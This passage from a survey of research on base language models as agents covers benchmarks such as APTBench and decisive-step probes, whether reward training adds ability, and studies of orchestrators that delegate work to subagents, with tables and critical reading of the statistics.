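Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same tendency that makes in-context learning work. A model continues the patterns in its context, whether they come from good demonstrations or its own bad answers. If they are right, base models should show the effect more than most models, though the study didn't test this. The same tendency would also explain why base models get stuck in loops, since a command that appears twice in the document is a pattern for the model to continue. ASAP's rule of skipping the repeated command keeps the pattern from growing.

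Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but an agent on a real task needs to know what it has already done. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the full record with short notes on past actions, all eight of their models scored 7 to 24 points lower.

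## Predicting agent ability from short questions

Testing a model on whole tasks takes thousands of attempts, and an unsuitable scaffold can turn a decent score into zero. Some researchers therefore test single decisions. They take the record of an agent that succeeded, cut it off just before one of its steps, and have a base model pick the next step from a list or write it. The model can't get stuck in a loop or forget to submit its work, but the test doesn't measure whether it would recover from its own mistakes, which base models seem to be bad at. Such questions can still be useful if the models that answer them well later become better agents.

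### Turning finished tasks into questions

Qin and colleagues built APTBench this way in October 2025, with 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about web research. In planning questions, the model chooses an overall plan or the next step. In most action questions, it writes the next command or final answer. Questions on "atomic" abilities test narrower skills, such as finding the faulty lines in a file or identifying which statements in a report are supported by a web page.

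The researchers made the wrong options differently for each type of question. For plans to install a piece of software, a language model spoiled the right plan by shuffling its steps, leaving out an essential one or adding a harmful one. For web research, it wrote five bad next steps for every good one, such as searching again for something the agent had already found. For repairs, the wrong options were language models' patches (sets of code changes) that had failed the tests. For questions about the next step in a repair, the wrong options were steps that the same agent took later.

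Nearly all the prompts begin with three solved examples, because a base model needs to be shown how to answer. Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy, and a written command counts as correct only if it matches the recorded one exactly, which is a very strict test. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt gives a setup plan and six earlier commands, the last two of which install the packages omegaconf and PyYAML. The correct answer is to install requests, a package the plan doesn't mention.

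Qin and colleagues tested 14 base models, some of which had agent data in their pretraining. The table gives software scores, in percent, for five of the 14.

| Question | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.5-Air | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a setup plan | 35.47 | 76.43 | 70.71 | 78.49 | 83.98 |
| Write the next setup command | 19.93 | 35.61 | 39.48 | 43.17 | 40.68 |
| Choose a fix for a setup error | 17.01 | 61.22 | 70.07 | 74.15 | 85.71 |
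| Find the faulty code | 26.15 | 25.09 | 28.98 | 26.50 | 33.57 |
| Choose the patch that works | 25.43 | 25.43 | 32.33 | 37.07 | 65.95 |
| Choose the next repair step | 27.16 | 52.67 | 39.92 | 33.74 | 52.26 |
| Write the next repair command | 17.84 | 27.80 | 26.97 | 0.00 | 30.29 |
| Choose a test that shows the bug | 25.19 | 28.68 | 26.32 | 29.06 | 28.02 |
| Average | 24.27 | 41.62 | 41.85 | 40.27 | 52.56 |

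Qwen3-4B averaged 38.75, so the big jump in the Qwen3 family came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues conclude that agent abilities emerge above a critical size. But two models from other developers, each with about 3 billion parameters, scored no better than Qwen3-1.7B, and Qin and colleagues themselves attribute that to training data.

Most of the jump also came from the setup questions. The larger Qwen3 models were no better than the smallest at finding faulty code. The 283 fault-finding questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25% on average and usually between 20 and 30%. Only Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B, both at 33.57%, clearly did better than that. A model can therefore gain 17 points on the average without getting better at an essential part of software repair.

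### A score of exactly zero

GLM-4.5 got none of the 241 repair commands right, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 26.97%. The zero is hard to believe, because every other model scored at least 11% and GLM-4.5 was the best of all 14 at writing setup commands. It is not below chance, as it would be on a multiple-choice question, because a model that has to write out a command will almost never get it right by guessing.

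The paper doesn't explain the zero, but prompt length may have contributed. The repair questions are 32,000 to 128,000 tokens long, compared with fewer than 4,000 for the setup commands, and Qin and colleagues shortened prompts that were too long for a model. If this removed the cue to write a command, the model would have had no reason to write one. GLM-4.5 also did worse than GLM-4.5-Air at choosing the next repair step, which involves equally long prompts. The software used to run the model is a less likely cause. The researchers ran GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air with different programs, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's models used the same program as GLM-4.5 and didn't have this problem.

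Whatever its cause, the zero places GLM-4.5 behind GLM-4.5-Air. If GLM-4.5 had matched GLM-4.5-Air on this one task, its average would have been 43.6 and it would have ranked higher of the two. Yu and colleagues describe a similar error in their own experiments, where a model scored zero because an overloaded server stopped answering requests and the scaffold recorded the missing answers as failed attempts. The model scored 34.7% when they reran the test. When a model does well on related tasks, an exact zero is a reason to read its raw output before drawing conclusions about it.

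### What a high correlation is worth

Qin and colleagues argue for APTBench mainly because it predicts how good an agent a base model will become. They compare it with MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on many subjects. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, yet their post-trained versions were spread over 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. APTBench scores followed SWE-bench Verified scores much more closely than MMLU scores did, and more closely still without the tasks that had the longest prompts. The two comparisons covered somewhat different models, because some developers never released their base versions.

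Yu and colleagues repeated the APTBench test on ten base models, eight of which Qin and colleagues had not tested, and got a similar result. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Without ties, it is

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. APTBench's software average had a rank correlation of 0.879 with the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

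Yu and colleagues also audited 1,682 of the software questions, mostly by automated review, and judged 43.2% of them invalid because the marked answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. In one question, options A and C both read "I need to run the script again", but only A counted as correct. Such duplicates can easily occur when the wrong options are an agent's later steps. Yu and colleagues were proposing a rival test, so they had some incentive to find faults, but this example is hard to dispute.

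In an audit, Yu and colleagues judged 90.5% of the questions about setup errors invalid, yet scores on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.770 with software repair. The best predictor, at 0.988, was the word overlap between a model's short answers to web-research questions in Chinese and the correct answers. That is the highest of 19 measures, so luck probably helped. These answers clearly don't measure the ability to repair software. The ten models range from weak to very strong, and a strong model tends to be better at almost everything, so many tests will put them in roughly the right order. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a test measures agent ability in particular.

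Some coding tests predict agent ability poorly. HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, had a rank correlation of −0.394 with SWE-bench Verified. MBPP, a similar test, had a correlation of 0.091, partly because the models' MBPP scores were bunched together. A test of completing code across several files did much better, at 0.830.

### Questions that a test suite can check

Yu and colleagues wanted questions whose answers did not depend on anyone's judgement. They collected successful trajectories from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on software tasks, and looked in each for what they call the decisive step:

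```
T* = the smallest T in C for which V(P_T) = 1
```

The researchers replay the agent's recorded code changes in a fresh copy of the project and run the task's tests. If the tests fail with all the changes made before a step and pass once that step's changes are added, that step completed the repair.

Running the tests is slow, so they use binary search. They check that the final code passes, then test the code at the middle of the record. If it passes, the search continues in the earlier half, and otherwise in the later half. Sixteen code changes take about five test runs instead of sixteen. This assumes that once the code passes, it keeps passing. If an agent fixed the bug, broke the code again and repaired it, the search might land on the second repair, which also turns failing tests into passing ones but isn't the first step to do so.

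Yu and colleagues give a base model the record up to the decisive step and test it there in three ways. One is to measure how probable the model finds the step that the agent took, in bits per byte:

```
bits per byte = −(sum of log2 p over the step's tokens) / (length of the step in bytes)
```

Lower scores are better. On one set of trajectories, the base version of Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.100 bits per byte and that of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.149. For a 200-byte step, that is 20 bits and about 30 bits, so the larger model would write exactly that text about once in a million attempts and the smaller one about once in a billion. The measure excludes the tool call's formatting so that it doesn't penalise models for not knowing the format.

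In the second probe, the model chooses among the agent's step and three alternatives that failed the tests. It may first reason for up to 1,000 tokens. The researchers ask each question four times with the options in a different order, because models tend to favour certain answer letters. The third probe gives the model up to three steps to finish the repair, and it passes if any of several attempts succeeds.

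They compared the results for ten base models with the SWE-bench Verified scores of their post-trained versions. Most of the ten are recent and were probably trained on agent records. The table gives the rank correlations for trajectories from SWE-bench Verified itself and from DeepSWE, a separate set of tasks.

| Probe | SWE-bench Verified trajectories | DeepSWE trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the agent's step | 0.915 | 0.964 |
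| Choosing the patch that works | 0.903 | 0.867 |
| Completing the repair, 16 attempts | 0.988 | 0.952 |

With ten models, 0.988 means that only two neighbours, Nemotron Ultra and Kimi K2, are out of order. Their post-trained scores differ by 0.6 points. When the researchers doubled the attempts to 32, the figure fell to 0.906 because the strongest models were solving most of the tasks and their scores bunched together. The DeepSWE column is a better guide to how the probes would do on new tasks. The differences between the probes mean little, since all the figures come from the same ten models and have no error bars.

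The probability measure best predicted the ranking on DeepSWE trajectories, but it hardly distinguishes a patch that works from one that doesn't. Yu and colleagues also used it to answer the multiple-choice questions, by picking the option to which the model gave the highest probability per byte. On the DeepSWE questions, this was right 26.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. When the models saw all four options together and could reason first, they were right 41.1% of the time. The measure may mostly reflect how well a model predicts code and agents' writing in general, which could be useful to a developer but falls short of being able to repair software.

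The post-trained versions also came from different companies with different training methods, and a company that builds a better base model may also be better at post-training. To check this, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models the same fine-tuning. All three probes correctly predicted the order of the fine-tuned models with one set of trajectories, but two of them ranked one pair in the wrong order with DeepSWE trajectories.

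### How much reward training adds

The third probe gives each model many attempts because a behaviour that a base model shows only occasionally may be enough for training to build on. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, its pass@16 on that task is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. But a model that always solves 5% of the tasks in a set and never solves the rest has a pass@16 of 5% on that set.

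Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to study what training by reward adds. They compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of hard mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

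An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set, and training raises that chance to 80% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The score then rises from 2% to 48% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99% to 60% with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in one training run. The single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

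They conclude that reward training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Because a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, they checked the reasoning by hand on problems that the base model rarely got right. In one test, the model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests. However, only the mathematics experiments started from true base models, while the programming experiments started from models that had already been post-trained.

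This result is some of the best evidence for latent ability, and Yue and colleagues probably made the base models look worse than they were by leaving examples out of their prompts. But agent training as a whole may still add ability, because companies usually teach agents by imitation as well as by reward. Yue and colleagues found that training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning did let it solve new problems. Reward training also needs some successes to reinforce, so a base model that never completes a task needs something else to get it started.

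Yue and colleagues suggest that their result might not hold for models that act over many turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Their measure, pass@(k,T), limits both the number of attempts k and the number of rounds T in which the model can use a tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model that doesn't know the director's name has to look it up first. If it has only one search, more attempts won't help.

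The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it is a post-trained assistant. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with imitation learning, using the same 200 questions and a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question. Each model then attempted 100 questions of each kind, 64 times per question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

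| Questions solved at least once | Before training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that reward training extends what an agent can do when one search depends on another. The trained model solved five of these questions that the original hadn't, and failed one that the original had solved. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would have come up 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, six questions also changed, three in each direction. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve it, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail all 64 more than half the time.

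The comparison between the two kinds of training is stronger. On the dependent searches, the reward-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. So training on the 200 demonstrations did more harm than good here. Zhai and colleagues also find that reward training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already used, and that most of the improvement was in how it used the information it found. These findings are closer to Yue and colleagues' view than the paper's conclusion suggests.

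*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues about reasoning too, so the question is unsettled even there. It is less settled still for agents, because searching ten paragraphs is a far smaller task than repairing software.

### Potential after training and ability from examples

APTBench and Yu and colleagues' probes predict how good an agent a model will be after training, which can differ greatly from how well the same model does with examples in its prompt. In the third probe, with 16 attempts on SWE-bench Verified trajectories, the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first and the base version of Qwen3.5-35B ranked sixth. But when given only the task statement, the DeepSeek model solved none of the tasks, while the Qwen model solved a fifth of them.

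Those whole-task attempts had no demonstrations in the prompt, so they don't show what DeepSeek's model could do with them. The probes are closer to prompting with examples in one respect, because the record before the decisive step is a long example of an agent at work. Yu and colleagues noticed that base models seemed to give the tool-call format a lower probability when the decisive step came early and the record held few earlier calls. If so, the models were learning the format from the record. However, unlike a demonstration from a different task, the record also contains another agent's progress on the same task.

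Researchers could test whether short questions predict prompted ability by giving ten or more base models the same demonstrations, running them on whole tasks, and comparing the results with their probe scores. Nobody appears to have done this. Only two of Yu and colleagues' ten models, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma 4 26B, also have published scores under ASAP, the scaffold adapted for base models. Qwen3.5-35B scores higher on both the probes and ASAP, but one pair of models is very weak evidence that the probes predict prompted ability.

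A probe that can tell a weak model from a strong one may not help developers choose between checkpoints from the same training run. Yu and colleagues' ten models range from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified after post-training, while two such checkpoints may be only a few points apart.

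## Whether examples can teach a model to delegate to subagents

When an agent works alone, its prompt grows at every step and its earlier mistakes stay in the prompt. An orchestrator can avoid some of this by handing parts of the task to subagents, which each start from a short prompt and send back only a report. A base model that can call tools can also start subagents, but using them well is harder. Nearly all the evidence on whether examples can teach this skill comes from post-trained models.

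### What an orchestrator has to do

An orchestrator has to decide whether to delegate at all, divide the task, and write briefs that make sense to a reader who knows nothing else about it. It also has to choose each subagent's tools and background material, check the reports, and combine them into an answer. This invented demonstration contains all of these parts:

```
Task: north.txt and east.txt are supply contracts of over 300 pages each.
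Which of them let the supplier raise its price in 2027?
Thought: Reading both here would take too much space. Neither depends on
the other, so a separate subagent can read each one.
Action: delegate(file="north.txt", tools="read, search",
  brief="This is a supply contract. Can the supplier raise its price at
  any time in 2027? Answer yes or no and quote the deciding clause.")
Observation: Yes. Clause 14: "The Supplier may revise prices each January."
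Action: delegate(file="east.txt", tools="read, search",
  brief="This is a supply contract. Can the supplier raise its price at
  any time in 2027? Answer yes or no and quote the deciding clause.")
Observation: No. Clause 9: "Prices are fixed for the term of this contract."
Thought: That settles it only if the term covers all of 2027.
Action: delegate(file="east.txt", tools="read, search",
  brief="This is a supply contract. On what dates does its term begin
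  and end? Quote the clause.")
Observation: Clause 2: "from 1 March 2025 to 29 February 2028".
Thought: The price in east.txt is fixed throughout 2027.
Answer: north.txt
```

The second brief repeats the first verbatim because the new subagent has not seen it. The report on east.txt is accurate but incomplete. An orchestrator that accepted the report would have got the right answer here, but the wrong one if the contract had ended in June 2027 and let the supplier set new prices.

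Pretraining probably prepares a model better for some of these parts of delegation than for others. Many programs split a list and call a function on each item, so dividing a task should be familiar. Emails and work tickets contain many briefs, but their readers usually know the project already, so a model that imitates them may leave out information a subagent needs.

### Teaching a model to split questions, 2022

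In *Decomposed Prompting* (2022), Khot, Trivedi and colleagues used worked examples to teach a model a simple form of delegation. The model's prompt, called the decomposer, contains examples of complex questions broken into simpler ones, each labelled with the name of the handler that answers it. A handler is usually a model with its own prompt and examples, but it can also be a search engine.

To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the decomposer first writes a question for a handler called "split", which returns the words. It then writes questions for a second handler, which finds the first letter of each word, and a third, which joins the letters. After each question, ordinary software calls the handler and adds its answer to the decomposer's prompt. The decomposer writes an end marker when no questions remain.

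The examples for the letter task used strings of three words, and the researchers tested Decomposed Prompting on strings of four and five. It stayed close to 100% accurate, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt became less accurate as the strings got longer. A single prompt that spelled out the same procedure also did worse, so giving each subtask its own prompt seems to have helped in itself. In another test, a weak model that couldn't reverse long lists directly did so by splitting the list in half, handing each half to a copy of itself, and joining the results in the opposite order.

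Some of the gains came mostly from better answer extraction rather than from dividing the work. On two sets of mathematical word problems, the researchers added a handler that only extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning. Scores rose from 78% to 95% on one set and from 36% to 50.6% on the other, because the original software had often failed to find the answer in that reasoning.

Most of these experiments used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model. But for questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles, Khot and colleagues used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI described as a base model. It dates from before tool-using agents were common, so its training data almost certainly contained few records of them. The prompt contained 15 worked questions. To find which country a roller coaster came from, for example, the model was supposed to ask a search handler which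 company built the ride, and then which country that company was from. The researchers tested this method on 300 questions from each of three datasets. The model did better on two of them than it did with a single search for the original question, and about equally well on the third.

So a base model can learn from examples to divide a question and write sub-questions that stand alone. The experiment did not test the other parts of orchestration, because the researchers chose the handlers and wrote their prompts in advance, every example showed delegation, and the decomposer used each answer without checking it.

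### Calling copies of the model from code

Later systems leave more of these choices to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the user's entire input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt. Zhang had introduced the method in a blog post that October, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has since built on it.

At first the model receives only the length of the input, its opening words and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to search or split the input, and the scaffold runs the code and returns the beginning of the printed output. The session also contains a function that sends any text to another model run and returns the answer. The cycle repeats until the model marks an answer as final.

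Because a subagent is a function call, a few lines of code can brief thousands of them:

```
labels = []
for part in parts:
    labels.append(llm_query("Give the topic of each question:\n" + part))
```

An orchestrator that has to write out every brief as a separate tool call could not delegate on this scale.

The main tests used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as its subagents, and Qwen3-Coder-480B. Both are post-trained models, but nobody had trained them to use this scaffold. (In the paper's tables, "base model" means GPT-5 without the scaffold, not a model without post-training.) CodeQA consists of questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to sort nearly every line of a long list into categories and compare the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of users whose lines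 meet some condition.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5, scaffold without subagents | GPT-5, scaffold with subagents | Qwen3-Coder, scaffold without subagents | Qwen3-Coder, scaffold with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

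GPT-5 on its own scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, did not fit in its context. On BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, most of GPT-5's gain came from storing the input outside the prompt, and subagents added little. Subagents added 20 and 14 points on the two OOLONG tests, where keyword searches are a poor substitute for reading every line, but those tests had only 50 and 20 tasks. Qwen3-Coder gained much less from subagents, and its CodeQA score fell ten points when it used them.

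Zhang and colleagues varied the examples they gave GPT-5 on OOLONG and looked at how it first tried to divide the task. Complete records of earlier runs greatly improved both the first division and the final score, even when the records were unrelated to the task. This is good evidence that a post-trained model can learn to delegate from demonstrations. The finding resembles the AppWorld result, in which a random trajectory gave GPT-4o most of the benefit of a well-chosen one.

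The examples did not work equally well for every model. The researchers had written the prompt for GPT-5. When they gave it to Qwen3-Coder, that model started thousands of subagents for simple tasks, so they had to add a sentence telling it not to use too many.

Explicit advice about dividing a task can also matter more than access to subagents. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of linked parts, GPT-5.2 could solve many of the parts but needed a person to tell it how to find them. It solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% with the scaffold, and 65.6% when the prompt also explained how to break such problems up. In mathematics, the scaffold lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6% without this advice and raised it to 32.0% with it.

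Some runs failed at the end. In one OOLONG-Pairs task, Qwen3-Coder had its subagents label all the questions, used code to build the list of pairs, and stored it in a variable. It then checked the list several times, repeated the whole procedure five times, and finally typed a different answer, which was wrong. Syntax errors in Qwen3-Coder's code also caused problems. When the researchers let subagents start their own subagents, up to three levels deep, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose to 76.0. Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA fell to 44.0, which the researchers attributed to subagents making the same coding errors as the orchestrator.

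Qwen3-8B, a small post-trained model, did poorly with this scaffold when it had only the prompt to learn from, but a small amount of training helped. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 1,000 records of Qwen3-Coder using the scaffold on unrelated tasks. Its scores rose by a median of 28% across the four tests, and it finished more than three times as fast. They trained it only in the orchestrator's role because they thought answering a brief was much like answering any other request. Part of what it learned was format. Qwen3-Coder had misused the marker for a final answer in 16% of the turns, and the researchers corrected such mistakes before training.

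### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) offers an explanation of why delegation helps, which Zhang first set out in a blog post that summer. A long task may be unlike anything the model was trained on, but if the scaffold splits it so that each model run gets a short, familiar prompt, no single run has to handle anything new. For example, a subagent that can label 50 lines can do so whether the full list has 500 lines or 500,000.

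To test this, they trained Qwen3-30B, a post-trained model, with rewards on short tasks and then gave it versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive scaffold, its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in line with its scores on the short ones. Without a scaffold, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones.

How the model called its subagents also mattered. In a more conventional scaffold called Pi, the model learned habits that worked only on short inputs, such as sending subagents fixed portions of the data or writing out long lists by hand. The recursive scaffold also did best when the researchers trained the model on one subject and tested it on another, for instance training it to match essays by writing style and testing it on matching mathematics problems.

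A learned strategy could also carry over to tasks it doesn't suit. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) looked for this effect and didn't find it. The trained model never used the wrong way of combining results more often than the untrained one did. One difference in accuracy looked like evidence at first, but its size changed with the random seed.

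The later paper also compares models' scores on eight difficult long-document tests before and after training on short tasks, which did not include these tests. The table gives the averages. Both models were already post-trained, and "untrained" means that the researchers had not trained them to use the scaffold.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Python session, no subagents | 16.1 | 36.5 |
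| Recursive scaffold, untrained | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive scaffold, rewards on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive scaffold, rewards on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Recursive scaffold, imitation on synthetic tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

Without training, whether a model can delegate when prompted depends heavily on the model. The scaffold lowered the older model's score by seven points and raised that of the newer one, Qwen3.8, by nearly 16. Qwen3.8 is a stronger model. It also came out after coding agents such as Claude Code had adopted subagents, so it may have already learned some delegation in post-training.

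After imitation training, Qwen3.8 used at least one subagent in 97.4% of runs, up from 43.2%. Its average number of turns fell from 18.4 to 6.5, and it used about half as many tokens. But scores can improve with little increase in delegation. Training with rewards on the synthetic tasks raised the average score by 6.8 points and the share of runs with a subagent by only two points.

The 58.5 in the last row partly reflects help from another model. For each of the eight benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 studied sample tasks, worked out a program that would solve them, and built synthetic tasks with different content that the same program would solve. The trained model had therefore practised a suitable way of dividing each kind of task, and might do less well on a kind that Claude had not analysed.

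Zhang and colleagues also compared instructing a model to delegate with training it to delegate. They took 87 tasks that the trained Qwen3.8 solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in random sets of four, so that solving one task revealed the next. If the tasks were independent, the model should have solved all four about 90% of the time (0.975^4). It did so only 55.2% of the time, because it worked through them in one growing context.

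A better method is to solve one task and pass the rest to a subagent with a fresh context. The success rate fell to 47.2% when the researchers suggested this in the prompt, but rose to 77.5% when they trained the model to do it. The same training lowered the success rate of the original Qwen3.8, which had not had the earlier training on single tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9%.

This is the clearest case in these studies of training succeeding where a prompt failed. But the prompt contained a hint rather than a worked example, and GPT-5 benefited a lot from complete examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether one or two full records of the method would have worked as well as the training.

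### Orchestrators that only delegate

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can only start a subagent or give the final answer. For each subagent it specifies an instruction, some background, a set of tools and a model. It can start up to ten subagents, each with up to 50 steps, and another model summarises what each one did.

The orchestrator and the subagents can be different models, so the researchers could change one and keep the other fixed. The table shows results on GAIA's 165 questions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the subagent model in every row.

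| Orchestrator | Correct | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single ReAct agent) | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained to orchestrate | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to orchestrate | 68.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, not trained by the researchers | 80.0% | $0.79 |

All the models were post-trained. With the same subagents, the choice of orchestrator changed the score by up to 23 points, so orchestration takes skill. A small model had some of this skill before fine-tuning, and gained 11.5 points after fine-tuning on 2,000 records of Gemini orchestrating. The fine-tuned model cost nearly twice as much to run and made 56% more attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying more often rather than from dividing tasks or writing briefs better. Gemini scored higher still without this fine-tuning, presumably because it is a much stronger model.

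Untrained orchestration worked on some other tests too. With Gemini as both orchestrator and subagent, AOrchestra scored 52.9% on a sample of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, against 34.3% for the best of the other scaffolds. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it scored 82%, against 64% for a ReAct agent. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent, AOrchestra scored 76% on the SWE-bench sample, less than the 84% DeepSeek scored working alone in a simple scaffold.

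Ruan and colleagues also tested how much background a subagent should get, using 50 GAIA questions. The system answered 86% correctly when subagents received only their instructions, 84% when they received everything the orchestrator had seen, and 96% when the orchestrator chose what to pass on. The best result is only five or six questions ahead of the others, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but both too little and too much background may do harm.

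The paper uses "in-context learning" to mean improving the orchestrator's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of the orchestrator's runs and edited the instructions over five rounds, but the orchestrator never saw a worked example. With several models available as subagents, the score on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The edits evidently helped a little, mainly by making the system cheaper.

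### A small model trained to direct larger ones

Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train an orchestrator in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model developed at Sakana AI, directs much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It writes its whole plan at once, as three lists of up to five entries each, which specify the model to use at each step, that model's subtask, and the earlier answers it may see. Software then carries out the plan and returns the last model's answer.

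The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model on 960 problems for 200 rounds. A plan that the software couldn't read got a reward of 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer got 0.5, and one that led to the right answer got 1. The prompt included instructions and example plans to speed up learning.

Those examples were apparently enough to get sensible plans, since the model already wrote sound subtasks early in training, though it rarely had one model check another's work. By the end of training, it was also assigning planners, giving more precise instructions, and having models verify and improve earlier answers. For simple factual questions, it learned to call just one model, according to Sakana AI's summary of the paper. The prompt thus seems to have been enough for the model to divide tasks reasonably, while it learned to have work checked, and perhaps when to delegate, from rewards.

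The finished Conductor scored 83.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench and 87.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The best of its workers scored 82.9% and 84.8% alone. Beating every worker is impressive for such a small orchestrator, but the workers carried out most of the work. The margins are also small for a system that may call five models per question. In Nielsen and colleagues' comparison, the Conductor also beat agents that revised their own answers up to five times.

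The basic Conductor never receives its workers' answers, so it can't change the plan when a worker fails. After some further training, the Conductor could name itself as a worker, read the team's answer, and either accept it or write a new plan.

### Measuring delegation fairly

A system with subagents usually uses more computation than a single agent, which can raise a score by itself. The comparison should therefore count everything that each system spends:

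```
cost = sum over all model runs of
       (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)
```

The total token count for a run has to include the tokens used by the subagents and by any model that summarises their reports, plus the tokens in the demonstrations, counted once for every step. When all the runs use one model, researchers can compare total tokens. When the subagents are cheaper models, the same number of tokens costs less, so researchers should report both tokens and cost.

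On GAIA, a user could run the single ReAct agent on a question 11 times for the price of one AOrchestra run with Gemini as orchestrator, even though Ruan and colleagues limited both systems to about the same number of steps. In three attempts, the single agent got 66.1% of the questions right at least once. That is well below AOrchestra's 80%, even assuming that someone could always pick out the right answer, so delegation probably did help. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the ReAct agent reached 82% in three attempts, the same as AOrchestra's score with one.

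Delegation can also save money. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues found that subagents raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs from 43.9 to 58.0 and lowered the average cost from $0.69 to $0.33. On BrowseComp-Plus, subagents raised the score by about three points but increased the cost from $0.44 to $0.99.

Even at equal cost, the final score doesn't show which part of orchestration went well. In one OOLONG task, Qwen3-Coder had to compare how often two categories occurred among 3,182 questions, and the instructions said not to estimate. It had its subagents label only about 1,000 of the questions and compared the totals for that sample. The answer happened to be correct, so the run got full marks even though the model had divided the task incorrectly.

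Researchers could test each part separately by controlling what surrounds it:

| Part | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Deciding to delegate | Include tasks that one agent can do more cheaply alone, and count how often the orchestrator delegates them. |
| Dividing the task | Supply a correct answer to every subtask, and check whether together they contain what the task needs. |
| Writing briefs | Give each brief to a capable model that sees nothing else, and mark its work. |
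| Choosing tools and background | Compare the orchestrator's choice with giving subagents everything and giving them nothing. |
| Checking reports | Replace one report with a false one, and see whether the orchestrator acts on it. |
| Combining reports | Supply correct reports from a good division, and mark the final answer. |

Some of these methods already exist in part, such as Ruan and colleagues' test of background material. In the 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues replaced subagents with prepared correct answers in some training tasks, but to save computation, not to measure anything. They also scored the subagents' labels on OOLONG separately and found them about as accurate on long tasks as on short ones. This suggests that performance on the long tasks is limited mostly by how the orchestrator divides the work and combines the results.

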